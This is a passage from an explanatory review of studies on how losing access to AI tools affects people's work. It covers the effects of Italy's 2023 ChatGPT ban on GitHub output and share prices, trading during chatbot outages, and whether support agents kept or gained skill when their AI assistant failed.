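| Productivity (projects started, commits, pull requests) | −6.4% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Knowledge sharing (reviewing others' code, reporting issues, discussions) | −2.8%, not significant | +9.6% |
| New programming languages used | −8.4%, weakly significant | +1.3%, not significant |

They conclude that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and the learning of new skills by 8.4%. The productivity figure is the best supported, because output fell while ChatGPT was unavailable and recovered when it came back, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

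The figure for knowledge sharing compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of losing access. During the ban, knowledge sharing did not change significantly. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that regaining ChatGPT freed up time for helping others, but it is unclear why developers didn't have that time in February, when they also had ChatGPT.

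Using a new language is also an odd measure of skill, because a developer can get ChatGPT to write a file in an unfamiliar language without learning it. The 8.4% fall is therefore better evidence about how developers perform with ChatGPT than about what they can do by themselves.

The effects varied with experience. Productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts. It did not change significantly among the middle half or the oldest quarter. The middle half used 15.2% fewer new languages during the ban, and its knowledge sharing was 22.3% higher after the ban than before it.

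### Why the studies disagree about novices

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before, 4 after the ban began | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything that day | How much a user produced that week |
| Novices | Newer half of accounts | Newest quarter of accounts |
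| Result for everyone | No significant change | 6.4% less output |
| Result for novices | Output on about 8% more days | 15.2% less output |

The results for all developers are fairly easy to reconcile, because a developer who makes four commits instead of five has produced less but still counts as active that day. The results for novices are harder to explain because they show opposite effects.

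Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to time, arguing that four days are too few to see the effects on a process as slow as software development. But when they analysed only the first week of the ban, they found that productivity fell by 8.7%, more than over the full four weeks. This result counts against their explanation, although they did not report that week separately for novices.

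The choice of comparison countries probably matters little. France supplied about four in five of Bonabi and colleagues' comparison users before matching. Kreitmeir and Raschky, who also included France, got similar results when they dropped each of their comparison countries in turn.

Easter is a more serious problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Good Friday, 7 April, was a public holiday in all four of their countries, but it is an ordinary working day in Italy. In most of Spain, the Thursday was also a holiday. If developers elsewhere began working less earlier in the week than Italians did, Italians would appear to have gained. Dropping Spain did not remove the result, so the Spanish holiday cannot fully explain it, but people in other countries also take leave before Easter.

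To check for this, Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the same comparison for Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They found no significant effects and took this as reassuring. But for less experienced developers, the 2022 estimate was a rise in output of 1.59 points, close to the 1.93 they attribute to the ban. This estimate was not significant mainly because the 2022 sample was smaller and the estimate less precise. Easter could therefore account for most of the apparent gain in output.

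Part of the gain in accepted code may be a recovery from a bad week rather than a benefit of losing ChatGPT. In another check, Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the ban had begun a week early. Less experienced Italians' score for accepted code was 0.61 points lower than expected in the last week of March, the "before" week in the main comparison. If that was just a bad week, a return to normal could explain about half of the 1.18-point gain.

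Holidays also cast some doubt on the other study. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that, compared with the last week before the ban, productivity was 8% lower in the first week, 3% lower in the second, 1% lower in the third and 7% lower in the fourth. The first week ended on Good Friday. The fourth included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday on 25 April, which fell on a Tuesday, so people who took the Monday off had a four-day weekend. The adjustment for working days covers the public holiday but not the extra leave. Developers gradually finding ways round the ban would explain why the effect faded after the first week, but not why it came back in the fourth.

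Productivity in Italy had also been slipping relative to the other countries before the ban. It was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks earlier than in the last week before the ban. None of these weekly differences is significant, and the recovery in May suggests that the ban had some effect of its own. Still, measured against that last week, the average fall is closer to 5% than to 6.4%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found gains among less experienced developers when they used counts, so yes-or-no outcomes are not a simple explanation for the disagreement. But the two studies treat counts differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky use logarithms, which give a lot of weight to someone going from no commits to one. The other study's Poisson model in effect follows the total, so the busiest people dominate it. If ten beginners each made one commit instead of none, and an eleventh made 50 instead of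 100, Kreitmeir and Raschky's measure would rise while the total would fall by 40. Both results could therefore be correct if casual beginners did slightly more and prolific ones did much less.

The two studies also define novices differently, but that alone can't reverse the result. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes people who had been on GitHub for six years, so it contains many developers whom Bonabi and colleagues would call intermediate. But the intermediate group's productivity also fell during the ban, by a statistically insignificant 5%, so adding some of them to the novices should only have made the novices' fall smaller.

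The age of an account is a poor guide to experience. A senior engineer may open a first GitHub account after 15 years at a bank, while a student may have had one since school. If new accounts belong largely to students, exams and university holidays, which differ between countries, could affect novices' output more than the ban did. They might also explain why novices' productivity was still 8.5% below its earlier level in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this shortfall as a lasting disruption to novices' work, but the estimate is only weakly significant.

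A modest fall in output across all developers seems more likely than a gain among beginners. The overall fall was measured against a longer baseline and is consistent with other GitHub research. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an estimate that generative AI is associated with 2.4% more commits. The 15.2% fall among novices is less certain because it is based on a smaller group and on the same holiday-filled weeks.

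### What the GitHub records leave out

Neither team could see who had been using ChatGPT, so their estimates are averages over all Italian developers in the sample, including those who had never tried it and those who kept using it through a VPN. If a fifth of developers relied on ChatGPT and only they were affected, an average fall of 6.4% would mean that they lost 32% of their output. If four-fifths relied on it, the same average fall would mean that they lost 8%. The data are consistent with both cases, though they imply very different degrees of dependence.

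To test whether developers had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages it fully supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They conclude that there was no substantial switching, since the two figures are statistically similar. But some switching would explain the smaller fall in the supported languages, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

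The GitHub records also cover only public projects, and most commercial software is private. An employee who lost ChatGPT may have set aside open-source work done as a hobby to keep up with paid work. The records would then show a drop in productivity even if the employee's paid output had not fallen.

The ban also can't show whether developers had lost skill, because those in the comparison countries had ChatGPT too. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so developers had had little time to lose skills. Any drop in output in April 2023 probably came from losing ChatGPT's help or from time spent looking for a substitute.

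### Share prices

Investors appear to have expected much larger losses than those recorded on GitHub. Bertomeu and colleagues compared 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe during the ban. They classed firms as highly exposed to generative AI if they were in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, industries whose tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. Shares in the exposed Italian firms did 8.7% worse than expected from the comparison in the main estimate, and between 6.8% and 9.2% worse when exposure was measured in other ways.

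The 9% estimate is the sum of two gaps between exposed and less exposed firms, not the amount by which exposed Italian firms' shares fell. In Italy, exposed firms did about 4% worse than less exposed ones, while elsewhere in Europe they did 4.7% better over the same weeks. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

Four weeks without ChatGPT is also unlikely to have done so much damage. A firm worth 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors must have been reacting to something bigger, such as the prospect of a permanent ban or strict regulation. Exposed firms' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues attribute to continuing uncertainty about the rules. Unrelated bad news for a few large Italian technology firms is another possible explanation,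 because the estimate gives large firms more weight. The share prices are therefore evidence that investors thought AI mattered to these firms, but they are weak evidence of how well the firms worked without it.

The same researchers came closer to measuring work in a later paper about financial analysts, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. Because both groups covered the same firms, news about the firms can't explain the difference. The text detection also provides evidence of actual AI use, which the GitHub studies lack.

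### Coding tools since 2023

This evidence concerns a chatbot that developers used in a browser window, copying code back and forth. Coding agents now edit files, run tests and submit changes themselves, so losing one could stop work that losing the ChatGPT of 2023 would only have slowed. The Italian results can't be used to predict whether losing an agent would help or hurt developers. For example, Kreitmeir and Raschky explain why beginners might do better without ChatGPT largely by its frequent mistakes, and agents may not make mistakes as often.

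The nearest later equivalent began on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all access to a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used only Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of the Fable users' pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to under 1% during it, when 75% named Opus 4.8.

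The switch made little difference. When Fable 5 was available, projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of the Fable users' pull requests within seven days, but this could easily be chance (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers did not slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned.

These developers had lost only their best model, which they had used for just three days, and they still had other AI models. The acceptance rate is also a crude measure. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the developers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and more than nine in ten were already being accepted before Fable 5 existed. The study is good evidence that developers can replace one strong model with another almost immediately, but it doesn't show what would happen if every coding agent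 failed at the same time.

Researchers are now much better placed to find out, because commits made with coding agents often name the agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits that name Claude as co-author, from 185,517 authors. Researchers could use such records to identify regular Claude users before an outage and compare them with developers who used a different agent. They would have to count all of the developers' commits, since those naming Claude will fall when Claude is down even if developers keep working by hand. They would also have to include the following day or two, to allow for postponed work.

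## Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock markets record activity in finer detail than GitHub does. The New York Stock Exchange's database of American share trades gives the time of each trade to the millisecond, so a researcher can compare trading in the minutes after ChatGPT failed with trading in the same minutes on days when it worked. The time of day matters because trading is heaviest just after the market opens and just before it closes, which makes even an ordinary lunch hour quieter than the average for the whole day.

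On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT was down from 12:41 to 22:54 New York time. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compared the 40 five-minute intervals before the market closed at 16:00 with the same intervals for the same stock on the five previous trading days, except 15 March, when ChatGPT had also failed. Like Valet's study of the Meta outage, it used earlier days in place of an unaffected group.

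### A fall in trading

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, were among the first to study trading during ChatGPT outages. They identified eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours, and found that trading volume fell significantly. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where all three worked, give different figures for the fall: roughly 10% of average volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Either figure is large, given that ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and that computer programs that never consult a chatbot place many of the trades.

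According to Chong, trading volume did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. A trader who has already read a summary of one company's results can still act on it after ChatGPT fails, but won't have a summary of the next company's results half an hour later. Volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when there was more to read, and for companies whose owners included many "transient" institutions, meaning funds that buy and sell frequently. Professional investors cut back more than retail investors, members of the public trading for themselves.

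In a working-paper version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used these falls to measure how much AI-assisted trading each company's shares attract. Suppose investors normally trade 100,000 shares an hour in each of two companies, a drugmaker and a water utility, but during outages they trade 88,000 in the drugmaker and 98,000 in the utility. The drugmaker would score 12% and the utility 2%, so the drugmaker's investors presumably use ChatGPT more. Cheng and colleagues found that shares with more AI-assisted trading, by this measure, had prices that better reflected the companies' real prospects in the long run.

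The measure requires no survey or access to ChatGPT accounts, but it is very noisy for a single company. If a stock's volume in a given two hours typically varies by 30% from day to day, averaging over eight outages still leaves an error of about 11% (30/√8), which is as large as the effect. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of companies than for judging individual ones.

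### Retail investors in 21 outages

He studied only retail investors, but over a longer period. The sample covers 2,340 stocks during 2023 and 2024, with 1.56 million five-minute observations and 21 full outages that overlapped US trading hours. Trading records don't show who placed an order, so He identified retail orders by their prices. American brokers often send retail orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges, at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public one. A purchase at $20.1275 instead of $20.13 was therefore probably a retail order.

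| Measure | Meaning | Change during outages |
|---|---|---|
| Retail volume | Number of shares that retail investors traded | −5.6% |
| Retail trade count | Number of trades they made | −6.3% |
| Volatility | How much the price jumped about from trade to trade | About −9% |
| Price impact | How far a trade pushed the price | −15% |
| Effective spread | The cost of trading at once instead of waiting for a better price | −4.4% |
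| Common movement within an industry | Share of price movements that a single shared pattern explains | From 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Common movement across the market | The same, for all stocks together | Down 5.6 percentage points |

In a typical five-minute period, retail investors made about 61 trades per stock during an outage instead of 65. The true falls in volume and trade count could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

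The last two rows measure whether stocks moved together. When the oil price jumps, airline shares tend to fall together, so one pattern explains most of their movement that hour. A single pattern explains much less when each share is reacting to its own company's news. Stocks moved together less while ChatGPT was down, and He concludes that ChatGPT normally acts as a "belief homogenizer", leading many investors to similar opinions about many stocks.

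### Quieter days

When He divided volatility into the parts that came from the company, its industry and the whole market, the market's part fell most during outages, by 27.5%. This is hard to believe, because economic news, interest rates and large institutions move the whole market, and retail investors making 6% fewer trades seem unlikely to reduce its volatility by more than a quarter. A simpler explanation is that some outages happened to fall on quieter days than the ones He compared them with. On quieter days, there would also be fewer trades, spreads would be narrower and stocks would move together less, so this coincidence alone could explain much of the table.

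With only 21 outages, such a coincidence is quite possible. The 1.56 million observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because other market events during an outage affect all the stocks together. The outage of 20 March 2023 accounts for about 9% of the outage time in the study, and its comparison days fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when bank shares were highly volatile.

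The falls in retail trading remained in checks that left out companies in the news, days with major economic announcements, short outages and outages that began before 10 am. Another check treated each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. Retail trading was lower than usual on those days as well, though not significantly. The t-statistics were −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for trade count, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages, where anything beyond about −2 counts as significant. Trading may therefore have been slowing already when ChatGPT failed.

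A similar puzzle appears in cryptocurrency markets. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages and compared some of them with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger that records every trade. When the value of a borrower's collateral falls too far, other people's trading programs can repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount. These forced sales occurred at a quarter to a half of their usual rate during outages. Wu does not explain this, but the outages may have happened to coincide with periods when few loans were short of collateral.

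Quiet days less convincingly explain why trading in Cheng and colleagues' study fell half an hour after ChatGPT went down, and why it fell most for companies with fresh news. The outages probably caused some of the decline, but how much is uncertain. The study by He is only partly independent confirmation, because at least eight of its 21 outages fall in the seven months that Cheng and colleagues covered.

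### Better informed, or wrong together

Both studies found that volatility, price impact and spreads fell during outages, but they interpret this in opposite ways.

Cheng and colleagues think the market behaves during outages as if well-informed traders had left. Dealers lose money when they trade with better-informed customers, so they charge everyone a wider spread to make up for it. If ChatGPT helps some investors understand news faster, an outage removes their advantage and dealers can narrow the spread. Prices also move less because investors are slower to act on the news. On this view, AI-assisted trading makes prices more accurate.

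He thinks that ChatGPT gives many retail investors the same view of a stock, and that together they overreact. Independent mistakes largely cancel out, whereas shared ones add up. Suppose that n investors each mistakenly buy or sell σ shares, and that ρ is the correlation between any two investors' mistakes. The typical size of their combined order is

σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For 1,000 investors who each order 100 shares, this comes to about 3,200 shares if their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0) and 100,000 if they all make the same one (ρ = 1). A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 10,500. A chatbot could therefore move prices without giving everyone the same answer, as long as its answers to many people tend slightly in the same direction.

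Later prices should help show whether people sell because they have understood bad news, in which case the price should fall and stay down, or because they are overreacting, in which case it should recover. In He's data, heavy retail selling while ChatGPT was available preceded a further fall over the next 15 minutes and a recovery over three to five days, which looks like overreaction. The pattern was weaker during outages. This difference was only marginally significant at first, but it became clearer at three days when He removed the part of selling that recent orders and price changes could explain.

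The results for buying don't fit this account. The March 2026 paper by He reports that outages made no significant difference to them, but the results He presented in June include a significant difference. Returns over the next three days were worse after heavy retail buying during outages than after heavy buying with ChatGPT available, as if ChatGPT had been helping people choose. Stocks with lopsided retail orders therefore did worse than others after outages, whether people had been buying or selling them. Neither interpretation predicts that, and it may only reflect how such stocks happened to perform after 21 particular dates.

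The most direct test of herding in He's paper found none. If ChatGPT leads retail investors to make similar trades, their orders should be more one-sided when it is working, and they were not. The balance between buying and selling did vary more during outages, which He interprets as a loss of coordination. But the balance also varies more by chance when there are fewer trades, just as ten coin tosses come up 70% heads far more often than a thousand do. If every trade were a coin toss, going from 65 trades to 61 would raise the standard deviation of the balance from 0.124 to 0.128, on the usual scale from −1 (all selling) to 1 (all buying). That rise of 0.004 is about two-thirds of the 0.006 increase He found.

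Investors also disagreed more about individual stocks during outages, according to He. Part of the evidence is that trading volume in the sampled stocks rose relative to the market as a whole. However, the sample includes only stocks that retail investors trade heavily. If professionals cut back more than retail investors, as Cheng and colleagues found, the relative volume of these stocks would rise even if no one's opinion of them changed.

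### When both could be right

Wang's working paper, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. In Wang's model, AI makes investors better informed but also makes their mistakes more alike. The first effect dominates while few investors use AI, but the second grows as more do, so prices become more accurate for a time and then less accurate. Wang estimates that the gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around mid-October 2023.

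All the outages Cheng and colleagues studied came before that peak, as did at least nine of the 21 in He's study, so timing can explain only part of the disagreement. If Wang is right, the signs of overreaction should be concentrated in the later outages in He's study, and this would be easy to check.

Wang also used outages to test whether prices absorb news more slowly without ChatGPT. The test relies on the variance ratio, which compares price changes over a long period with those over q shorter ones:

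VR = variance of the return over q periods ÷ (q × variance of the return over one period).

If each price change is independent of the last, the ratio is 1. If prices absorb news slowly, each change tends to be followed by another in the same direction, and the ratio is above 1. If prices overshoot and then reverse, it is below 1. Wang found that the ratio rose during outages and concluded that prices were absorbing news more slowly. That conclusion is natural if the ratio is normally 1 or more, but if it is normally below 1, the increase could mean that prices were overshooting less, which is what He would expect.

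Tracking prices after specific news reports would be more informative. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic did this in a March 2026 paper, which LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. They matched news reports from March 2023 to November 2025 with outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and measured how each company's shares then performed against similar shares. A slower response to news during outages would support Cheng and colleagues, while a smaller response with less of a reversal afterwards would support He.

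The two sides may also be describing different investors. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, had ChatGPT answer questions about companies from transcripts of their conference calls. They then measured how much its answers helped to explain each hedge fund's trades, beyond what ordinary financial data could. A fund at the 75th percentile of this measure earned 3–5% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than one at the 25th. Other kinds of investment company saw no significant gain.

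Sheng and colleagues also found that the hedge funds' gain was smaller when ChatGPT had more outages, and took this as evidence that ChatGPT had caused the gain. But He's 21 outages took up about 35 hours of trading time in two years, or 1% of the total. If funds earned a 4% gain evenly through the year, losing 1% of the time would reduce it by 0.04 percentage points, far too little to detect. Something else about periods with many outages may explain the result. In their August 2025 version, Sheng and colleagues put the gain at 2–4%, and the abstract and introduction no longer mention outages.

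The evidence on retail investors supports both views. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou, who used ChatGPT to judge how positive companies' earnings calls were over 19 years. Professional short sellers, who bet on prices falling, traded in line with these judgements before ChatGPT existed. Retail investors began to do so almost immediately after its launch, and the pattern nearly vanished during outages. This is better evidence than He's that ChatGPT led retail investors to act alike, because it links their trades to ChatGPT's judgements. But those judgements also helped to predict later returns, so the study doesn't show that retail investors were overreacting.

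Where people use AI may also matter. Peng and co-authors studied AI-written posts on two investment sites from 2022 to 2024. The posts helped prices reflect information on Seeking Alpha, which vets its articles, but encouraged speculation on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum.

Evidence from longer periods supports Cheng and colleagues on accuracy but complicates their account of trading costs. The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that measures of trading costs fell after ChatGPT's release for the companies where AI could be most useful. Spreads widened during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, according to asset manager Mirova's summary of work by Bertomeu and colleagues. ChatGPT therefore seems to make trading cheaper over weeks or months, yet spreads narrowed during outages of an hour or two.

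One explanation is that a short outage only removes some traders' head start, while a long one also reduces the information available to everyone. Mirova's estimate of a 29% drop in Italian analysts' forecasts during the ban is consistent with the first explanation. The other explanation is that the outages happened on quiet days.

### Many users of one model

He's argument depends on ChatGPT giving different people similar advice. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) found that lasting differences between users explained most of the variation in a chatbot's answers to investors. People evidently ask different questions and get different answers. This counts against everyone receiving the same tip, but a small shared bias in the answers would still be enough to move prices.

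Traders who act alike do harm mainly when their shared view is wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI traders all received accurate information about what a stock was worth. The more of these traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the stock's true value. In an interview with Lee, Cheng worried that if almost everyone used a single AI tool and it relied on false information, the whole market would go wrong, and the few who disagreed might be unable to correct it.

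Trading programs that let an AI model make the decisions could make herding more likely, because no human could ignore the model's advice. The evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI traders herded less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Both used artificial settings, and nobody has tested which behaviour prevails in real markets.

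### Trading less and deciding worse

These studies are good evidence that investors use AI, but a fall in trading doesn't show that they have lost the ability to decide without it. Someone who stops trading when ChatGPT fails may be able to read the transcript of a company's earnings call, but find it easier to wait an hour than to read about 7,000 words. To detect deskilling, researchers would need the same investors' results from before they used AI, or results from investors who don't use it, and anonymous trading records provide neither.

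A fall in trading is not a direct measure of dependence, because investors care about their returns. Someone who skips a trade during an outage might miss a profit, avoid a loss or make the same trade later.

As with the Italian developers, the average fall doesn't reveal how strongly the outages affected the people who used AI. In surveys that He cites, more than 40% of retail investors use generative AI for investment decisions. If AI normally informs 40% of retail trades, a 6.3% fall means that about one in six of those trades disappeared, but if it informs only 10%, nearly two-thirds did. The study can't distinguish these cases because it has no data on individual accounts or on what anyone asked ChatGPT. A researcher would need to link brokers' records of who traded with OpenAI's records of who was using ChatGPT.

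Wu's cryptocurrency data come closer to showing what people need AI for, because the ledger records both when traders release new programs and when their existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell by a third (95% interval 8% to 51%). It was again down by a third two days later and seemed to recover on the third day. Existing programs traded as usual, apart from the unexplained drop in forced sales. Wu concludes that these traders depend on AI to write their programs but not to run them.

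That conclusion is plausible, since the programs must act within milliseconds and a chatbot takes seconds to reply. But traders released fewer than four new programs a day on average, so the estimate is based on small numbers. The same people also released about as many programs of other kinds as usual during outages, which Wu takes as evidence that nothing else was slowing them down. But if they needed AI to write code, one might expect their other programs to be late too, unless these were mostly routine copies.

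All of these studies could miss some dependence on AI because users can switch to another tool during an outage. ChatGPT had few strong rivals in early 2023, but Cheng told Lee that large institutions now usually have several AI tools, so he doubts that one tool's failure could shut down the market. Cheng argues that switching makes the estimated effects of ChatGPT a lower bound on the effects of AI in general, although that holds only if the outage days were otherwise ordinary. He also tried to study Claude and Gemini outages but found their public records too incomplete.

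Lu, Xu and Vulicevic treat failures of several providers as a separate category, which should reduce this problem. The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026, which happened during US trading hours, would be a useful addition to their study. If trading fell much more that morning than during earlier outages of ChatGPT alone, investors had probably concealed part of their dependence in those outages by switching to other providers, although one morning is a very small sample.

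## Customer-support agents when their AI assistant failed

Customer-support records that identify who handled each chat can show how well someone worked before they had AI, which anonymous trading records can't. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used such records to study 5,172 support agents, 1,636 of whom received an AI assistant. When the assistant failed, these agents finished chats faster than they had before they first used it. This is the clearest evidence from outages that using AI can leave people more capable, although the detailed results are less convincing than the overall finding.

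### An assistant that agents could ignore

The agents answered technical questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small American businesses. Most worked in the Philippines. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong, and half of all chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access.

An outside supplier built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The supplier trained the model further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the company's best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

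The supplier could train only a few agents at a time and the company had bought a limited number of licences, so agents received the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not. They found that the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

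These gains could mean that agents were learning, or only that they were passing on the AI's suggestions. In the second case, the gains should disappear whenever the suggestions stopped.

### Chats during outages

The supplier wrote reports on its most serious outages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to identify periods when the assistant was unavailable in a large share of chats. One outage began on the morning of 10 September 2020, when an engineer crashed the system by running a load test, which sends heavy artificial traffic to see whether a system copes. On an ordinary day, the assistant offered no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

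This outage is a good natural experiment because its cause had nothing to do with customers or agents. However, the main rollout had not yet begun, so the agents affected were probably the 22 in a pilot that started in August, who had used the assistant for six weeks at most. Evidence of what agents had learned after three months therefore has to come from later outages.

For each agent, the researchers compared the length of chats during outages with their length before adoption. They adjusted for the calendar month and for the agent's time in the job. The second adjustment matters because agents improve with practice even without the assistant. New agents who never had it went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

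When the assistant was working, chats were about 10–15% shorter than before adoption. During outages about a month after adoption, agents were barely faster than before adoption. During outages after three months, they were faster even without its suggestions. Agents in the top third for following suggestions in their first month became faster during outages, but those in the bottom third did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

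If that is right, the agents' unaided performance rose, the opposite of deskilling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in April 2023 that AI "may lead to worker learning", and their later published abstract reports evidence that it does.

### The results week by week

An appendix to the November 2024 working paper estimates the change in chat length for each week after adoption. The table averages these estimates over longer periods. Each figure is the change in minutes from the week before the agent received the assistant. Chats averaged about 42 minutes overall.

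| Weeks since adoption | Assistant working | Outages, all agents | Outages, agents who followed most suggestions | Outages, agents who followed fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −4.4 | −1.6 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| 6–9 | −4.0 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −3.1 |
| 10–12 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −5.3 | −2.9 |

The gain during outages varied with experience, peaking in weeks 6 to 9 and then shrinking. By week 12, the last in the appendix, it was 2 minutes, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +4 minutes. The evidence for a gain after three months therefore comes mainly from weeks 9 to 11.

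The agents who followed the fewest suggestions also seem to have improved. In early outages, their chats took 7 minutes longer than before adoption, but in weeks 6 to 9 they took 3 minutes less. That is an improvement of 10 minutes, compared with about 4 for the agents who followed the most. This makes the contrast between the two groups much weaker evidence that following suggestions caused the learning. It doesn't show that ignoring the assistant was the better way to learn, because the estimates for the agents who followed the fewest suggestions are very imprecise and none exist for weeks 1 and 2.

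The two groups may have been measured against different comparison groups. The analysis of the closest followers covers 1.2 million chats, so it must include at least 300,000 from agents who never received the assistant. The analysis of the other group covers only about 324,000 chats, so it must leave out most of the 945,000 chats by those agents.

In the strangest result, chats in weeks 6 to 9 were more than 3 minutes shorter during outages than when the assistant was working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents may have been handling different kinds of chat during outages, which is more plausible than the assistant slowing down agents who had learned from it.

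### Other reasons for shorter chats

Outages account for at most 3% of chats after adoption, so a few unusual days could strongly affect the results. Many agents also received the assistant at about the same time. The average share of a team that had it rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. One outage on a quiet day that January would have affected many agents six to nine weeks after adoption and made that stage look especially good. The published margins of error allow for similarities between chats by the same agent, but not between chats in the same outage, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

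Agents often handled several chats at once, and an outage may have changed how many. Suppose an agent normally handles two 40-minute chats at once, or three an hour. Without suggestions, the agent takes one customer at a time and finishes each chat in 30 minutes, or two an hour. Each chat is 25% shorter, but the agent helps a third fewer people. The company's records include the start and end time of each chat, so researchers could check whether this happened.

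Outages also did not always affect every agent. Agents who had signed in before a crash could keep receiving suggestions, while those who signed in later got none. If the analysis counts both groups as working through an outage, some of the apparent learning is due to the assistant's help.

Chats were also getting shorter before agents had the assistant. In the data for the outage comparison, they shortened by about 2 minutes between ten weeks and one week before adoption. If that trend had continued, it would explain about 2 of the 7.4 minutes gained in weeks 6 to 9. Among the closest followers, it would explain about 3 of the 7.3 minutes.

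A short chat does not necessarily mean the problem was solved, because an agent under pressure might suggest restarting the software and end the conversation. The company recorded only monthly figures for how many problems each agent solved, so nobody knows whether customers got their problems fixed during an outage. When the assistant was working, agents did not seem to be rushing customers in this way, since the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

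But agents can work faster without solving more problems. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a similar assistant that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave to randomly chosen support agents. Those agents finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Among the best agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

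Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not report outage results by skill, so the most skilled agents may have performed worse during outages even if agents improved on average. With the assistant working, these top agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that some were sending an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply.

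Despite these problems, the study is useful evidence against a large, general loss of skill. If a few months with the assistant had made most agents much worse at their jobs, their chats should have become longer when it failed, but in weeks 6 to 11 they were consistently shorter. The evidence that agents had become better than they would have been without AI is weaker, because it depends on the outages happening on otherwise ordinary days.

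### Learning from suggestions

The way the assistant worked makes it plausible that agents learned from it. Before they had it, agents received brief weekly coaching from managers, who could review only a few chats and often told agents to be quicker without explaining how. The assistant suggested specific wording for the current customer, and agents who used it could see straight away whether it helped. For instance, an agent who rarely summed up the problem might try it at the assistant's suggestion and find that customers liked it.

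Agents also kept practising their skills while using the assistant, because they had to read each suggestion and decide what to do with it, and they rejected most of them. In about a third of chats, the assistant made no suggestions because it had too little training data on the topic, so an outage prolonged a situation that agents already handled every day.

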